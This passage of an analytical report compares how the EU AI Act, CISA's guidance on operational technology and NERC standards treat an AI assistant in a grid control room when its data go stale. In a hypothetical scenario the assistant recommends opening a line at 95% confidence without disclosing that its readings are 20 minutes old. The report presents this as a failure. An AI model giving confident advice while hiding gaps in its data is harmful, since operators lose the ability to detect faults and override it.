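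Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias. An assistant that fills gaps in its data without marking them makes several of these tasks difficult. For example, operators who cannot see that a recommendation rests on old readings have no reason to override it, even though they are able to.

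Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Under the Article, technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, can provide robustness. Because the Article leaves the means open, a provider could meet the requirement with a second source of data, a conventional program that takes over, or an assistant that withholds its advice. Tests like those of Tjhay and colleagues could supply evidence of robustness, but Article 15 sets no pass mark.

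Article 26 requires the grid company to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people and monitor the system. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the company has reason to think that using the assistant as instructed may endanger health or safety, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. This is the closest the Act comes to an order to stop, but it applies to the system as a whole and would be poorly suited to a telemetry gap that lasts 20 minutes.

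### Advice from security agencies

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) creates no legal duties, but it comes closer to addressing the practical problem. Operational technology means computer systems, such as SCADA, that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the document with other American agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

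It advises infrastructure companies to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as when an AI system's outputs fall below performance or safety limits, but it doesn't give values for them. Companies should also know the conditions in which the AI stops producing reliable results, including how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real events. For a predictor like that of Lehna and colleagues, false alarms could far outnumber real failures.

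AI systems should fail without disrupting critical operations, and emergency procedures should cover how to bypass or replace them. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors and keeping time-stamped logs of inputs and outputs. Vendors should disclose signs that a product can give improper advice, and operators should be able to switch AI features off.

Returning to a conventional tool does not correct faulty SCADA data, so a fallback plan for poor data also needs another source of information.

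The document is unusually firm that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. This does not rule out an assistant that explains a solver's results to an operator, because the assistant is not making the decision. But the document gives as its reason that language models can invent plausible information and pass it to decision-makers, and that risk remains when a human makes the final choice.

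NERC's publications on AI in real-time operations are also advisory, because guidance cannot change what a standard requires. Binding rules do not appear to be close. None of the standards projects that Coyne listed as recently or currently open for comment or ballot in August 2026 was about AI in control rooms. They dealt with matters such as cloud services and large computing loads.

### A region goes silent and the assistant continues

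Suppose a communication fault cuts off all readings from a region of twelve substations at 17:00. SCADA keeps the last values it received, and the state estimator continues to solve using them. The last real-time assessment was at 16:55. At 17:20 the assistant recommends opening a line in that region and states a confidence of 95%. It does not mention that the region's readings are 20 minutes old.

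In North America, the company must have a criterion for stale readings and must show operators which readings fail it. If the criterion is two minutes, their screens should flag the region from 17:02. Because the gap affects the assessment, the company must work with whoever supplies the data to address it. The next assessment is due by 17:25, whatever the assistant does. If the outage lasts until 17:30, the company must notify its coordinator and the neighbours it knows are affected.

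The company could do all this and still leave the assistant running. TOP-010 requires the warning to reach the operator but not to appear beside the recommendation, so an operator might see the warning as a coloured region on one screen and an unqualified instruction on another.

In the EU, the same behaviour would be hard to defend for a high-risk assistant from December 2027. The provider could have foreseen the fault, the operator could not easily detect it from the assistant's output, and the assistant has shown little resilience to it. The Act does not specify a remedy, so the provider could have the assistant give a warning, widen its range, request data or give no answer.

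| Question | North American standards | EU AI Act, if high-risk | CISA's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must operators learn that readings are old? | Yes, by the company's own criteria | They must be able to detect anomalies | Staff should check AI output against other sensors |
| Must the assistant itself give the warning? | Not stated | Not stated, but a warning would help to meet Articles 14 and 15 | Not stated |
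| Must someone assess the grid without it? | Yes, every 30 minutes | Not stated | Return to non-AI or manual methods |
| Must the assistant stop advising? | Not stated | The company must suspend use if it has reason to see a danger | Yes, below a threshold that the company sets |
| How old or incomplete may the data be? | The company decides | No figure | No figure |

The assistant can abstain without violating any of the three texts, provided that operators have another way to assess the grid. If it withdraws its advice at 17:20, the operator has five minutes left to complete an assessment that may take 15 by hand. An inaccuracy alarm at 17:02 would have left 23 minutes. A company that lets its assistant abstain should make sure it does so early enough for the operator to meet the 30-minute limit.

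Records matter if someone later asks why the operator opened the line. NERC's rules require transmission operators to keep evidence on the quality of their analysis for only a rolling 30 days, unless an investigation requires longer. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. A useful log would include the age of each reading behind the advice, since the recommendation and its confidence alone would not reveal the fault.

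The rules leave out a threshold partly on purpose, because how much data an assistant needs depends on the decision. The company still has to choose one, and it can use the same threshold in its TOP-010 procedure, in the instructions under Article 13 and as the threshold that CISA recommends setting. For the region that has stopped sending readings, the assistant might withhold any advice affecting a line there once the last readings are two minutes old, unless the advice would be the same for every plausible value of the missing data. An auditor could check whether the assistant followed that rule, but could not use any of these texts to judge whether two minutes was the right limit.
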